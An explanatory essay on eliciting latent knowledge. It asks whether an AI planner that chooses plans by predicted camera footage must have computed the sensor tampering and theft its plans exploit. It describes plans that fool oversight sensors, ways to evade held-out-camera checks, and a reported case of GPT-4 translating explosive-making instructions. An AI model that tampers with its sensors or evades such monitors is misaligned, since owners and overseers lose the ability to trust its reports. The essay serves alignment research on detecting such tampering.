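# Whether a planner must have computed the harms its plan exploits

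## Planners, predictors and plans that only look good

Some AI systems act by generating many possible plans, predicting what each would lead to, and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Often they predict only their sensor readings, since those are what developers have on record and can check. A plan can then rank highest because it would lead to a good outcome, or just because it would make the sensors show one.

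Suppose a system chooses a plan from a great many because of its predicted sensor readings, then carries it out. The plan only makes the sensors show a good state, and it does harm that they don't detect. Does it follow that some part of the system had computed the harm? People might find a way to extract that information before they approve a plan, but only if the system contains it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, usually discuss this question using the example of a stolen diamond.

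### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a building called the SmartVault that exists to protect one diamond. It has a great many sensors and actuators, the moving parts that a computer can operate. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to use the actuators against a skilled thief, so the owner gives that job to an AI system.

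The core of the system is the *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. (Strictly, it produces a probability distribution over possible videos, but this example treats the forecast as a single video.) Developers can grade the forecast automatically by comparing it with what the camera later shows, so the predictor can become good at forecasting how actions affect the footage without anyone understanding those actions.

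People cannot follow most of these sequences, but they can watch a predicted video and judge whether it looks all right. The developers collect such judgements and train another model to reproduce them. This model outputs the *score*, a number for how good the predicted video looks. The *search* generates candidate action sequences, has the predictor forecast a video for each, and returns the sequence with the highest score. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search that tries everything, leaving out the learned shortcuts a practical system would use to decide what to try. In symbols, if o is the footage so far, P the predictor and J the judging model, the search returns the action sequence a that maximizes J(P(o, a)). Here, "planner" means the search and the predictor together.

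The formula has no term for the diamond. A reader explained why in a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work. The camera is a function from states of the world to pictures, and many different states produce the same picture. J takes only pictures as input, although the owner cares about states.

One of those states has a screen in front of the camera. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a robber puts up the screen, which plays a film of the room with the diamond in place. If the screen takes a second to go up, the camera records it going up. Suppose the robber makes ten attempts, starting at one second and halving the time with each attempt, and that the tenth, at about two thousandths of a second, fits between two frames of video. Only the tenth attempt gives footage that looks perfect. The vault's own actuators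 could also put up the screen, and a search that had all ten versions among its candidates would select the one that no viewer can detect.

Adding sensors makes it harder for a plan to fake a good outcome, but the method stays the same. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* includes a small grid world in which two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them and a pressure plate measures the weight of whatever is on it. A plan can fool these sensors by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the diamond's weight onto the plate.

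### The reporter

Developers add a *reporter* so that the owner can ask about the room itself. Christiano and colleagues picture a predictor that first infers what is going on and then extracts a video from the result. The reporter branches off after the first stage. It takes in the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and outputs an answer. If the reporter answered honestly, the owner could reject the screen plan without understanding how the screen works. Cotra made this explicit in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center post, where she said that people need not be able to understand how the theft is carried out, as long as they can understand the outcome, that the diamond is no longer in the room.

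Training such a part is difficult because developers can mark its answers only in cases where people are sure what happened. At least two very different reporters get full marks on those cases. A *direct translator* turns the predictor's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. On all ten screens, the direct translator gives much the same answer, that the diamond is gone. The human simulator gives that answer on the first nine, but on the tenth it answers that the diamond is safe.

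*Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows but does not show in its outputs. In the vault, that means finding a training method that reliably produces the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for proposals in early 2022, received 197 of them, and awarded $274,000. It also published counterexamples to the main families of proposal, and its staff judged that these covered about 90% of the entries. Later work has tried a more modest tool, a detector that flags cases a model handles unusually. Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that such detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks tested.

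All of these efforts presuppose that the predictor contains something worth translating.

### Three facts about one plan

The screen plan involves three facts, and whether the planner knew about each is a separate question. The first is that the predicted video looks good. The second is *tampering*, meaning any event that makes the sensors show a safe diamond regardless of what has happened to the real one. A convincing fake on the pedestal counts, even though nobody has touched the camera. The third is *theft*, meaning that the diamond has left the vault.

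*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) contains a version of the vault in a few lines of code. The vault is a list that starts out holding a diamond object. The three measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". One line of code can replace the printed description with fixed text that names a diamond, another can take an item out of the list, and a programmer can write either line without the other.

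The room with the camera allows the same combinations:

| What happens | Video looks good | Tampering | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actuators stop the robber at the door | Yes | No | No |
| The robber walks out with the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| The screen goes up and the robber takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The screen goes up and the robber leaves the diamond where it is | Yes | Yes | No |
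| The screen goes up, the robber takes the diamond, and the screen later rips | Only until the rip | Until the rip | Yes |

If the diamond has been stolen and the video still looks good, then, short of a massive coincidence, something has tampered with the sensors to make them show a diamond that is not there. The Alignment Research Center suggests going further and defining theft so that an action does not count as stealing the diamond if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason.

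The converse does not hold. Once the screen is up, the camera records the same film and the score is the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond. Christiano and colleagues also describe a robber who tampers with the camera first and goes through with the theft only if nobody could notice. At that point it is already clear what the owner will believe, but not what will happen to the diamond.

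Whether the planner "knew" is therefore at least two questions, one about the tampering and one about the theft, and they may have different answers.

### What it means for a fact to be in a computation

"Knew" is ambiguous in another way. A fact can be *computed and stored* in a computation, which means that some part of the machine's memory takes one value if the fact holds and another if it does not, and later steps can read that value. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) uses the example of a chess program that stores its queen's position in a record of the board, which it updates after each of the opponent's moves.

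A machine may store a fact in a different form from the human version. A predictor might record what is at every point in space. It would have no entry for "the diamond is safe", but a reporter could find the diamond among the points and check whether it is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues use this example to illustrate what a direct translator would do.

*Implicit dependence* is weaker. The output varies with the fact, but no part of the computation represents that fact separately. One example uses the game of life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal after four steps. In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a model fills a grid at random, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs the readings of two sensors 25 cells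 apart on a diagonal. The second sensor fires 100 steps after the first far more often than it would by chance, because gliders travel from one to the other. Removing a glider usually removes its pair of readings, even though the model has entries only for cells and not for gliders.

A reporter could recover some implicit facts but not others. Anyone who knows a glider's five-cell pattern can look for it in the stored grid. Other facts take a different kind of inspection. Cummins describes a circuit-testing program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, it may have no record that the power supply works, but a person who knows the order of the steps can tell that it does. He also imagines directions to his house that consist only of lefts, rights and counts of intersections and houses. Whether they succeed depends on where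 he lives, but a reader who had no map and had not walked the route could not work out the location from them, or even tell whether a second set of directions led to the same house, because that depends on how the streets are laid out.

Finally, a fact can *follow from what is stored without ever having been worked out*. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, points to an absurd result of theories on which a person knows every consequence of what they know: anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, would know all its theorems. In the vault, the starting position of every object, the planned actions and the laws of motion may together settle whether the robber gets the diamond out from behind the screen. But a predictor that stores all of these has not necessarily done the calculation. Some calculations may be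 infeasible in practice, like recovering a message from its encrypted form.

A reporter can pass on only what the predictor computed. If it tried to do the missing work itself, it would be acting as a second predictor, and the ELK problem as Christiano and colleagues state it allows little extra computation for that. The system must take about as long to run, and a similar amount of computation to train, with a reporter as without one. The omission also wouldn't count as a failure under their statement of the problem. They rule out an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer, and they give informal criteria for knowledge instead of a definition. If nothing in the planner worked out that a robber would steal the diamond, a reporter can meet this standard even if it answers that the diamond is on the pedestal after the theft.

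The owner's options depend on which facts are in the planner and in what sense. If the predictor computes and stores the tampering, an honest answer about whether the camera shows the real room is enough to reject the plan, even if nothing has computed the theft. If the score depends on the tampering only implicitly, the result depends on whether the tampered and innocent cases leave different traces for a reporter to read. If the planner computed neither tampering nor theft, questions will not help, and the owner has to install more sensors or confine the search to plans that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on either, because extra sensors may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and if plans that nobody can follow turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to use them anyway.

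## The argument that a plan cannot exploit what the search never computed

The main reason to think the predictor contains something worth translating is that its task is difficult. In the screen plan, it correctly forecast what the camera would record after the screen went up, when the picture no longer came from the room. Christiano and colleagues find it intuitive that such a predictor "knows" about the tampering (their quotation marks). Otherwise, they argue, it could not have forecast that footage accurately.

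They make a related point in an appendix, which lists ways to get a recording of safe, happy people without any such people. The data might not come from the camera, the camera might work perfectly but point at a moving picture, or the people in front of it might be actors or machines built to look human. Each breaks the usual causal chain between scene and recording. The recording could then show almost anything, and it shows normal life only because someone did extra work to make it look normal.

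With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. The search returned the plan because the predictor forecast a good-looking video for it.
2. The forecast was accurate, so carrying out the plan really would produce that video.
3. After the tampering, the video no longer depends on what is in the room, so a forecast based on the room alone would be wrong.
4. A faked scene can look like almost anything, and it looks normal only because of extra work, so a forecast that ignored the fake would not come out right by luck.
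5. Therefore the forecast took the tampering into account.
6. Therefore the predictor knew about the tampering, and the knowledge is there for a reporter to pass on.

The word "knew" first appears in the last line.

### Forecasting with the tampering left out

Suppose the predictor had no information about the screen. It would forecast the footage from the rest of the plan, in which a robber walks up to the pedestal and lifts the diamond in full view. The judging model would give that video a low score, and the search would not return the plan. So if the search did return the plan, the screen must have affected the forecast.

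This reasoning fails when the fake matches the truth. Suppose the vault's own actuators put up the screen on a night when no robber comes. A predictor that overlooked the screen would still correctly forecast that the camera would record an undisturbed room. So the argument applies only to tampering that changes what the camera records. More generally, it applies only to the parts of a plan that raise its score. A plan can also do incidental harm, meaning harm whose absence would leave the score unchanged.

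Where the fake picture differs from the room, luck is not a plausible explanation for it. Even a crude picture of 100 squares, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, so a screen that lit its squares at random would almost never show an intact room.

However, the planner need not have done the extra work itself. Christiano and colleagues describe someone who removes a chair at 7:05 and replaces it with one that looks identical. The new chair looks right because that person chose it carefully. Likewise, the robber may have made the film that plays on the screen, and the predictor can forecast that the film will play without working out how he made it. The argument requires only that the forecast respond to the film.

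In another of their examples, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of really stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of these plans repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory. This looks innocent, but it can corrupt neighbouring locations, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. A predictor that has learned this gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering and a 50% chance of looking safe. A person who notices the repeated reads without understanding their effect still estimates a 2% chance of looking safe. If about half of these plans do look safe, the predictor has evidently learned something about memory access that the person has not.

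The conclusion follows most directly for the kind of predictor that Christiano and colleagues use as a test case. It uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Some variables may be coarse, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others very fine, such as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and the planned actions, calculates joint probabilities for all the others, and uses them to predict the later footage. If it predicts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, those joint probabilities must somehow reflect the tampering.

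Even here, no single variable has to represent tampering, which might be spread over thousands of voltages. Christiano and colleagues also expect a real predictor to be messier, with rules of thumb, correlations and different models for different situations. They use the Bayes net because they want a training method for reporters that never fails, and such a method has to work on this predictor too. That is a good reason to study the Bayes net, but it doesn't establish whether other predictors represent tampering in the same way.

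### A method the system does not know about

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, which Christiano wrote in 2022, argued that if the worry is that the AI itself will tamper with the sensors, it can hardly do so by a method it does not know about.

The commenter's example was "etheric interference", an imaginary way of fooling sensors that nobody has heard of and that never appears in the training data. It also never fails, so the recordings contain no discrepancy from which an AI could learn that it exists. If criminals used it on the vault, they would fool both the predictor and the owner. The commenter regarded this as a lack of capability rather than a failure of alignment, and thought developers would fix it in the ordinary way, by catching the criminals in the act and training the AI on the new data.

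Christiano agreed that cases like this did not worry him. The AI cannot predict that a given action would fool the sensors through etheric interference, so it will not select an action that exploits the interference. Suppose that running one of the vault's motors at a certain speed would set off interference that made the cameras show the diamond in place while a robber carried it away. This plan would fool everyone, but the predictor has no information that connects the motor to the footage. It predicts that the cameras will show the robbery, just as it would with the motor off, so the search discards the plan.

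A planner might still set off the interference by accident. The commenter answered that an AI acting nearly at random would probably have many other unintended side effects, so its developers would notice and correct the error. That would not work for a class of actions that neither people nor the AI understood and whose only side effect was to fool the sensors, but the commenter considered such a class very unlikely.

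This version is harder to reject than the argument from accurate forecasting because it is about choice. A forecaster who is right once may have been lucky, but a system that keeps choosing plans that involve tampering, out of a great many that don't, must have something in it that responds to whatever makes those plans work.

But "a method it does not know about" can mean either a method that nothing in the system responds to, like etheric interference, or one that the system has no separate idea of. Christiano distinguished the two in his reply, saying he was worried only about tampering whose success the AI predicts with the same laws or ways of reasoning it learned from ordinary cases. The AI might have come across etheric interference in training, or learned a physics good enough to imply it. An AI with such a physics could calculate that a certain motor speed leads to perfect footage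 and choose that speed without ever marking the footage as fake. Christiano's model for this was a test for prime numbers that a few other numbers also pass.

### One plan out of a million

Choosing the highest-scoring plan can by itself make tampering likely. Suppose the search considers 1,000,000 plans. Ten look good on camera because they tamper with it, one looks good because it protects the diamond, and the rest look bad. The 11 good-looking plans tie for the highest score and the search picks one of them at random, so it has a 10 in 11 chance of picking a plan that tampers with the camera.

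| Kind of plan | Number | Chance in a random draw from all plans | Chance in a random draw from the top scorers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks good through tampering | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 in 11 | 90,909 times |
| Looks good through real protection | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 11 | 90,909 times |
| Looks bad | 999,989 | Nearly 1 | 0 | None |

Choosing by score has raised the chance of tampering from 1 in 100,000 to about 91%. If the scores were independent of tampering, P(tampering | top score) would equal P(tampering), and the chance would have stayed at 1 in 100,000. The scores must therefore carry information about tampering. Someone who knew only the scores could rule out tampering in 999,989 plans, which removes about 97% of the uncertainty, measured in bits, about whether a given plan tampers.

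A single choice can be strong evidence of this. An investigator might be 99% sure that a planner's scores are unrelated to tampering, with the only other hypothesis being that they work as in the table. If the investigator then learns that the planner has picked a plan that tampers, that choice is 90,909 times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, so the odds on the second hypothesis go from 99 to 1 against to about 918 to 1 in favour. The evidence is this strong only because tampering is rare among the candidates. If one candidate in ten tampered, even a planner that always chose tampering would choose it only ten times as often as one whose scores were unrelated to it.

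The same figure appears twice in the last column of the table. Choosing by score made tampering 90,909 times as likely, and it made real protection 90,909 times as likely too. There were ten tampering plans for every protective one among all the candidates, and there are still ten to one among the top scorers. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

P(tampering | top score) / P(protection | top score) = [P(top score | tampering) / P(top score | protection)] × [P(tampering) / P(protection)]

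The score depends only on the predicted video, which looks equally good whether or not the plan tampers, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds remain 10 to 1. The score gives no information about which of the 11 plans that the search might return tamper.

Suppose the person who did not understand the feature learns that the predictor gives the memory-access plans a 50% chance of making the diamond look safe. The person can infer that the feature helps either with tampering or with keeping the diamond safe, but cannot tell which from the forecast. Since the two seemed equally likely to begin with, at 1% each, the person ends up with about 25% for each. Christiano and colleagues stipulate that their predictor understands the mechanism, so it assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to protection. But a predictor that had learned only the total would forecast equally well how often the diamond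 looks safe.

The million plans also show that the extra work behind a convincing fake can take place in the search, so nobody has to design the fake. The search has the predictor forecast a million videos and keeps only 11, which look normal because the search discarded all the videos that looked abnormal.

### Seven signs that a model knows

Whether any of this amounts to knowledge depends on the standard. Christiano and colleagues, who do not really expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem, list seven informal criteria for the case where a model gives a wrong answer although a better one was available. Together, these would strongly suggest that the model knew better:

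1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, in this case and in all the relevant training cases.
2. The wrong answer and the better answer are very different.
3. The thing in question has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands everything relevant about how people use language. Where people can work out the truth, it would answer correctly if that improved its training results.
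5. The thing matters to the task on which developers trained the model, so that the best output depends on it.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing, and this correlation causes the model to do better at its task.
7. In this particular case, the model does significantly better at its task than it would in some counterfactual where the wrong answer was the better one, and it does so because of that same feature.

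Christiano and colleagues state twice that the seven criteria are not necessary conditions, so a model might fail several of them and still know. The criteria may not be quite sufficient either. Christiano and colleagues can imagine a case that meets all seven in which, intuitively, the model did not really know, and they leave such cases to human judgement. They offer the list to help people recognize clear failures, and they do not know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary situation.

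In the first case, tampering, a robber steals the diamond from behind the screen, the owner asks whether the camera is showing the real room, and the reporter answers yes. This case easily meets most of the criteria. The question is concrete, the answer is yes or no, and people understand what a screen does to a camera. The forecasting task also depends on the answer, because the camera records a film if the screen is up and a theft if it is not. The criterion about language requires a capable enough model, and a predictor trained only on video might not meet it.

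The criterion about a feature of the computation is much harder to satisfy from the argument alone. A high score does not qualify as the feature, because its correlation with tampering depends too heavily on the mix of plans to be robust. Ten of the 11 top scorers among the million plans tamper, but if the million had included 1,000 protective plans instead of one, only 10 of the 1,010 top scorers would tamper, or about 1%. A better candidate would be something inside the predictor that changes when the screen goes up but not when the actuators stop the robber at the door. Many predictors may contain such a thing, but choosing the screen plan does not prove that this one does.

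The last criterion depends on which counterfactual one uses. If the same robbery had happened without the screen, the camera would have shown the real room and the forecast of an undisturbed pedestal would have been badly wrong, so the predictor clearly does better in the actual case. If the camera had instead shown the real room because the actuators had stopped the robber at the door, the same forecast would have been right, so the predictor does equally well in both cases. Christiano and colleagues ask only for "some kind of counterfactual", which allows either comparison.

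The result is different for the theft. Suppose the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the vault, and the reporter answers yes. This question is concrete too, and people know what an empty pedestal looks like. The diamond's position usually affects what the cameras show, so learning a feature that tracks it would help a predictor across the training data as a whole. In this case, though, the footage is the same with or without the theft, so the feature does not help predict it, and the case fails the last criterion.

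The predictor could still have computed the theft, because it can do so without meeting the criteria. A predictor that calculates the path of every object in the room would track the diamond out of the vault, with or without the screen. But the accurate forecast is not evidence that the predictor calculated those paths.

A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake is a harder case for this argument. Christiano and colleagues write that if the system predicts a diamond on camera *because* it will make such a swap, it very likely understands that the real diamond is not in the room. A predictor that modeled the removal but not the fake would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal. But a predictor that modeled neither would forecast a diamond on the pedestal, and the camera would show one. Its forecast would be as accurate as that of a predictor that modeled the whole swap. Christiano and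 colleagues exclude this case by writing "because", which assumes that the swap entered into the forecast.

### From dependence to representation

One possible reply defines knowledge as dependence. Ramana Kumar suspected that a later approach to ELK did this, taking "the predictor knows P" to mean that some explanation of the predictor's outputs starts from P in its model of the world. The approach looks for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts safe-looking diamonds in ordinary cases, then checks whether the same explanation applies in a new case. Kumar wrote that in a counterexample, the predictor would have to correctly forecast a safe-looking diamond and "know" that the diamond is unsafe, while the usual explanation still applied. He thought no such case could exist, because knowing that the diamond is unsafe would already rule out the usual explanation.

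A definition like that changes what counts as knowledge, but the owner would still have to find the explanation inside a real network. Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center, writes in *Returning to ARC* that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. He puts the odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at less than 50-50. His example is GPT-5.6, a language model that solves a high proportion of simple maths problems. Anyone can measure that proportion by running the model, but nobody can derive it by analysing how the model works. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of the center's researchers obsolete.

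Without such a definition, the argument stops at its fifth line. It shows that the forecast, and therefore the score, depended on the tampering. To reach the sixth, it would have to show that the predictor also represented the tampering, storing something that would have been different if the plan had really protected the diamond.

Showing that the score depends on the screen and showing that the predictor represents the tampering require different comparisons. To show dependence, it is enough to compare the screen plan with the same plan without the screen, which scores lower. To show representation, one has to compare the screen plan with a plan that protects the diamond, which scores the same. A predictor might first work out whether the plan fools the camera and whether it protects the diamond, then combine the answers into a forecast, in which case it would have stored the fact of the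 tampering along the way. But it might also arrive directly at "the video will look good", which is true of both plans. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano called a predictor of this second kind extremely weird, and accepted that in some sense it "doesn't know" whether its forecast comes from real events or from tampering. The argument would rule out such a predictor only with the further premise that no predictor can forecast a good-looking video for both plans without at some stage storing which one it was given.

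## Harms that a plan causes but does not need

Even with that premise, the argument would not cover incidental harms. An effect of a plan is incidental if removing it, while leaving the rest of the plan alone, does not change the plan's score. If the score falls, the plan needed that effect.

The screen plan needs the tampering, because without the screen the camera would record the robbery. With the screen in place, the camera records the same footage whether or not the diamond is stolen, so the plan does not need the theft. Choosing this plan is therefore evidence that something in the planner responded to the screen, but not that anything in it responded to the loss of the diamond, which is what the owner cares about.

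"Removing" an effect means changing it and whatever follows from it, but not its causes. Suppose one motor raises the screen and unlocks a back door, through which the robber leaves with the diamond. If removing the theft meant switching off the motor, the screen would stay down, the camera would record the robber at the pedestal, and the score would fall. The theft would look necessary only because it shares a cause with the screen. The test therefore keeps the motor running and the screen up, and supposes that the diamond stays where it is.

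The same harm can be incidental to one plan and necessary to another. John Wentworth's post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* mentions a thief who uses the real diamond to produce the fake sensor readings. The thief might carry it out to a van, point a camera at it and send the picture to the screen. This plan needs the theft, because the screen would show the inside of an empty van if the diamond had never left the vault. A forecast that left out the theft would therefore be wrong.

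### A camera that the score ignores

Tampering can be incidental too. Wentworth wanted to detect it without training a reporter, and proposed keeping some of the sensors out of the score. The predictor still learns to forecast all of them, but the search maximizes only

E[u(scored readings after the plan) | do(plan), scored readings before it],

where u measures how good the readings look and "do(plan)" means that the system carries the plan out. The held-out readings appear nowhere in the formula, so a plan that fools only the scored sensors gets the same score as a plan that fools every sensor. If fooling the held-out sensors uses up anything that could make the main deception more reliable, the search will prefer a plan that leaves them alone. Developers can then compare the two sets of predicted readings and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

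A commenter on the post pointed out a gap in the check, using the example of two identical cameras next to each other on the ceiling, only one of which counts towards the score. Their pictures normally agree, apart from a shift of about one pixel. A photograph stuck over the scored camera's lens would break the agreement, but a screen far away from both cameras would fool both, and their pictures would still agree. Fooling the unscored camera defeats the check, but it is incidental to the plan, which would have scored just as well if that camera had somehow seen past the screen.

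The score does not distinguish between these plans, so the outcome depends on which kind is more common. If nine in ten of the top-scoring plans use a distant screen and the rest cover a lens, a search that breaks ties at random will get past the check nine times out of ten. Another commenter expected the problem to grow with the number of scored cameras. Covering a single lens is easy, but when the score uses most of a grid of cameras, the easiest plan is probably one action that fools them all, such as putting a counterfeit diamond on the pedestal. The commenter thought the method would work best if developers held out a whole kind of data that takes separate work to fake. For example, a pressure plate would register the diamond's missing weight even behind a screen, unless the robber left something equally heavy on it.

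An effect that is incidental to the planner's score may be what someone else wants. The robber has his own reasons for taking the diamond, and perhaps for fooling every sensor in the building. Wentworth thought that held-out sensors would probably be enough to catch tampering by the planner itself, but not by a robber like this. If the diamond had a tiny flaw, developers could still notice that the flaw was missing from later footage, but only if the robber had not known about it.

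### The vault as a causal diagram

The removal test has a precise counterpart in research on AI incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the system's decision, one or more stand for what it maximizes, and the rest for everything else that matters.

A diagram of the vault needs six nodes. The plan affects the screen and the diamond, so it has an arrow to each. The screen and the diamond each have arrows to the scored camera and the held-out camera, because what a camera records depends on whether the screen is up and where the diamond is. The scored camera has an arrow to the score, but the held-out camera has no outgoing arrows.

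Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a node X as follows. For every optimal policy, which here just means every plan with the top score,

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here o is the footage so far, U is the score and d is an alternative plan. The term U_{X_d} is the score the top plan would get if X alone were set to the value it would have had under d, with the effects of that change carried forward through the diagram. The definition tests whether replacing one effect of the plan changes the expected score.

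Suppose the robber is too skilled for the vault to stop, so every top-scoring plan uses the screen. Alternative d lowers the diamond into a safe under the floor. The diamond survives, but the camera shows an empty pedestal, so the score is low.

| Node | Under the screen plan | Under d | Path from the plan through this node to the score? | Does the score change if this node takes its value from d? |
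|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Up | Down | Yes | Yes, it falls |
| Diamond | Stolen | Under the floor | Yes | No |
| Scored camera | Intact room | Empty pedestal | Yes | Yes, it falls |
| Held-out camera | Intact room | Empty pedestal | No | No |

The last two columns differ for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram *admits* an incentive on a node exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that node to something the system maximizes. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one way of filling in how each node depends on the nodes before it. The diamond is on such a path because the camera records a theft when the screen is down. The arrows cannot show that raising the screen cuts this connection. So we can tell from the diagram alone that fooling the held-out camera is incidental, but to tell that the theft is incidental, we also need to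 know how the camera's picture depends on the screen.

The definition also concerns what all the best plans have in common. If a plan that really stopped the robber tied for the top score, there would be no incentive on the screen, because that plan would score the same with the screen up or down. To find out what a particular plan needs, we have to apply the inequality to that plan alone.

If developers respond to the gap by adding the held-out camera to the score, the camera's picture would lie on a path to the score in the diagram. A top-scoring plan would then need to fool the camera, and the argument from the planner's choice would also apply to that deception. But the developers would lose their independent check, because the search would favour plans that fool the camera.

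### Intending an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) reverse the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They leave the harm in place and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to cause it. On their simplest definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will, because he would start the fire even if the car were certain to burn anyway. In the vault, doing nothing would score as well as the screen plan if the screen were certain to go up by itself, but a guarantee that the robber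 would get the diamond would not improve the score.

Ward and colleagues' definition gives a better answer than the removal test when a plan includes a spare. Suppose the plan puts up two screens, one behind the other, both showing the film. If either were missing, the other would still hide the robbery, so the removal test classifies each screen as incidental. But if either screen were certain to go up anyway, doing nothing would score just as well, so Ward and colleagues' definition classifies both as intended. The removal test should be applied to combinations of effects as well as single ones. Ward and colleagues consider combinations in the opposite case, where the agent needs several outcomes together, by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would be enough if all of them were guaranteed.

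Their full definition also depends on what the agent believes about the world. Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him with the car, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else.

This limits how much the definition can help determine whether a planner knew about the harm. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. Using this result to show that the predictor represents the tampering would be circular, because we would need to know that the tampering was in the predictor's model before we could say that the planner intended it. A diagram of the real vault avoids the circularity, but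 it only shows what the score depends on.

Ward and colleagues also propose a test that needs only the system's behaviour. An experimenter makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system then acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by asking it to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused when the user no longer needed to learn.

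Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the request named it, in which case it had not worked out the harm when it produced the translation. Or it may have understood the text and the harm all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the word appeared. Both explanations fit its behaviour, so this test does not settle the owner's question either.

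### The bomber who needs people to seem dead

All of these tests also depend on how one describes the harm. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake needs the real diamond to be off the pedestal, because the fake has to stand there, but it does not need the diamond to leave the vault. The plan therefore needs the harm if "the harm" means that the real diamond is no longer on its pedestal, but not if it means theft.

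Moral philosophers have long debated the same difficulty. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. In the standard example, one bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering, while another destroys a military target and foresees that this will kill just as many civilians. Defenders of the doctrine want to say that only the first bomber intends the deaths.

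Jonathan Bennett argued in 1981 that even a bomber who targets civilians to demoralize the enemy need not intend their deaths. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) explains that the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. By this standard, hardly anyone who kills for a purpose intends a death. Philippa Foot had earlier imagined a party of cave explorers who use dynamite on a man stuck in the only exit, then explain that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces. She thought it ridiculous to count his death as a mere side effect, but saw that it would be hard to say how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

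One reply is that the bomber could have made the civilians seem dead in some other way, but the way he chose was to kill them. Delaney, in *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect*, and Pruss, in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, both make this reply, although Pruss warns that it doesn't handle subtler cases. In a causal diagram of this reply, an arrow runs from the deaths to the appearance of death, so removing the deaths also removes the appearance, and the plan fails. On Bennett's reading, separate arrows run from the bombs to the deaths and from the bombs to the appearance, so the appearance survives when the deaths are removed. The test gives a clear answer for either diagram but doesn't determine which diagram is correct.

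McMahan objects in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) that this kind of reply proves too much. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only by using a flame-thrower at close range. Many defenders of the doctrine want to say that she intends to disable the attacker and merely foresees his death. But if the bomber must intend the deaths because killing is how he makes people seem dead, then she must apparently intend to kill, because killing is how she disables the attacker.

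Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the question of closeness. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve the agent's purpose, and whether that involvement is at least part of what harms them. He called harming people in this way direct agency, and thought it harder to justify than causing the same harm in other ways. The second bomber does not do this, because he has no use for the civilians. The first bomber may not intend any deaths, but he does intend that the civilians "be violently impacted by the explosion of his bombs", and that is what kills them.

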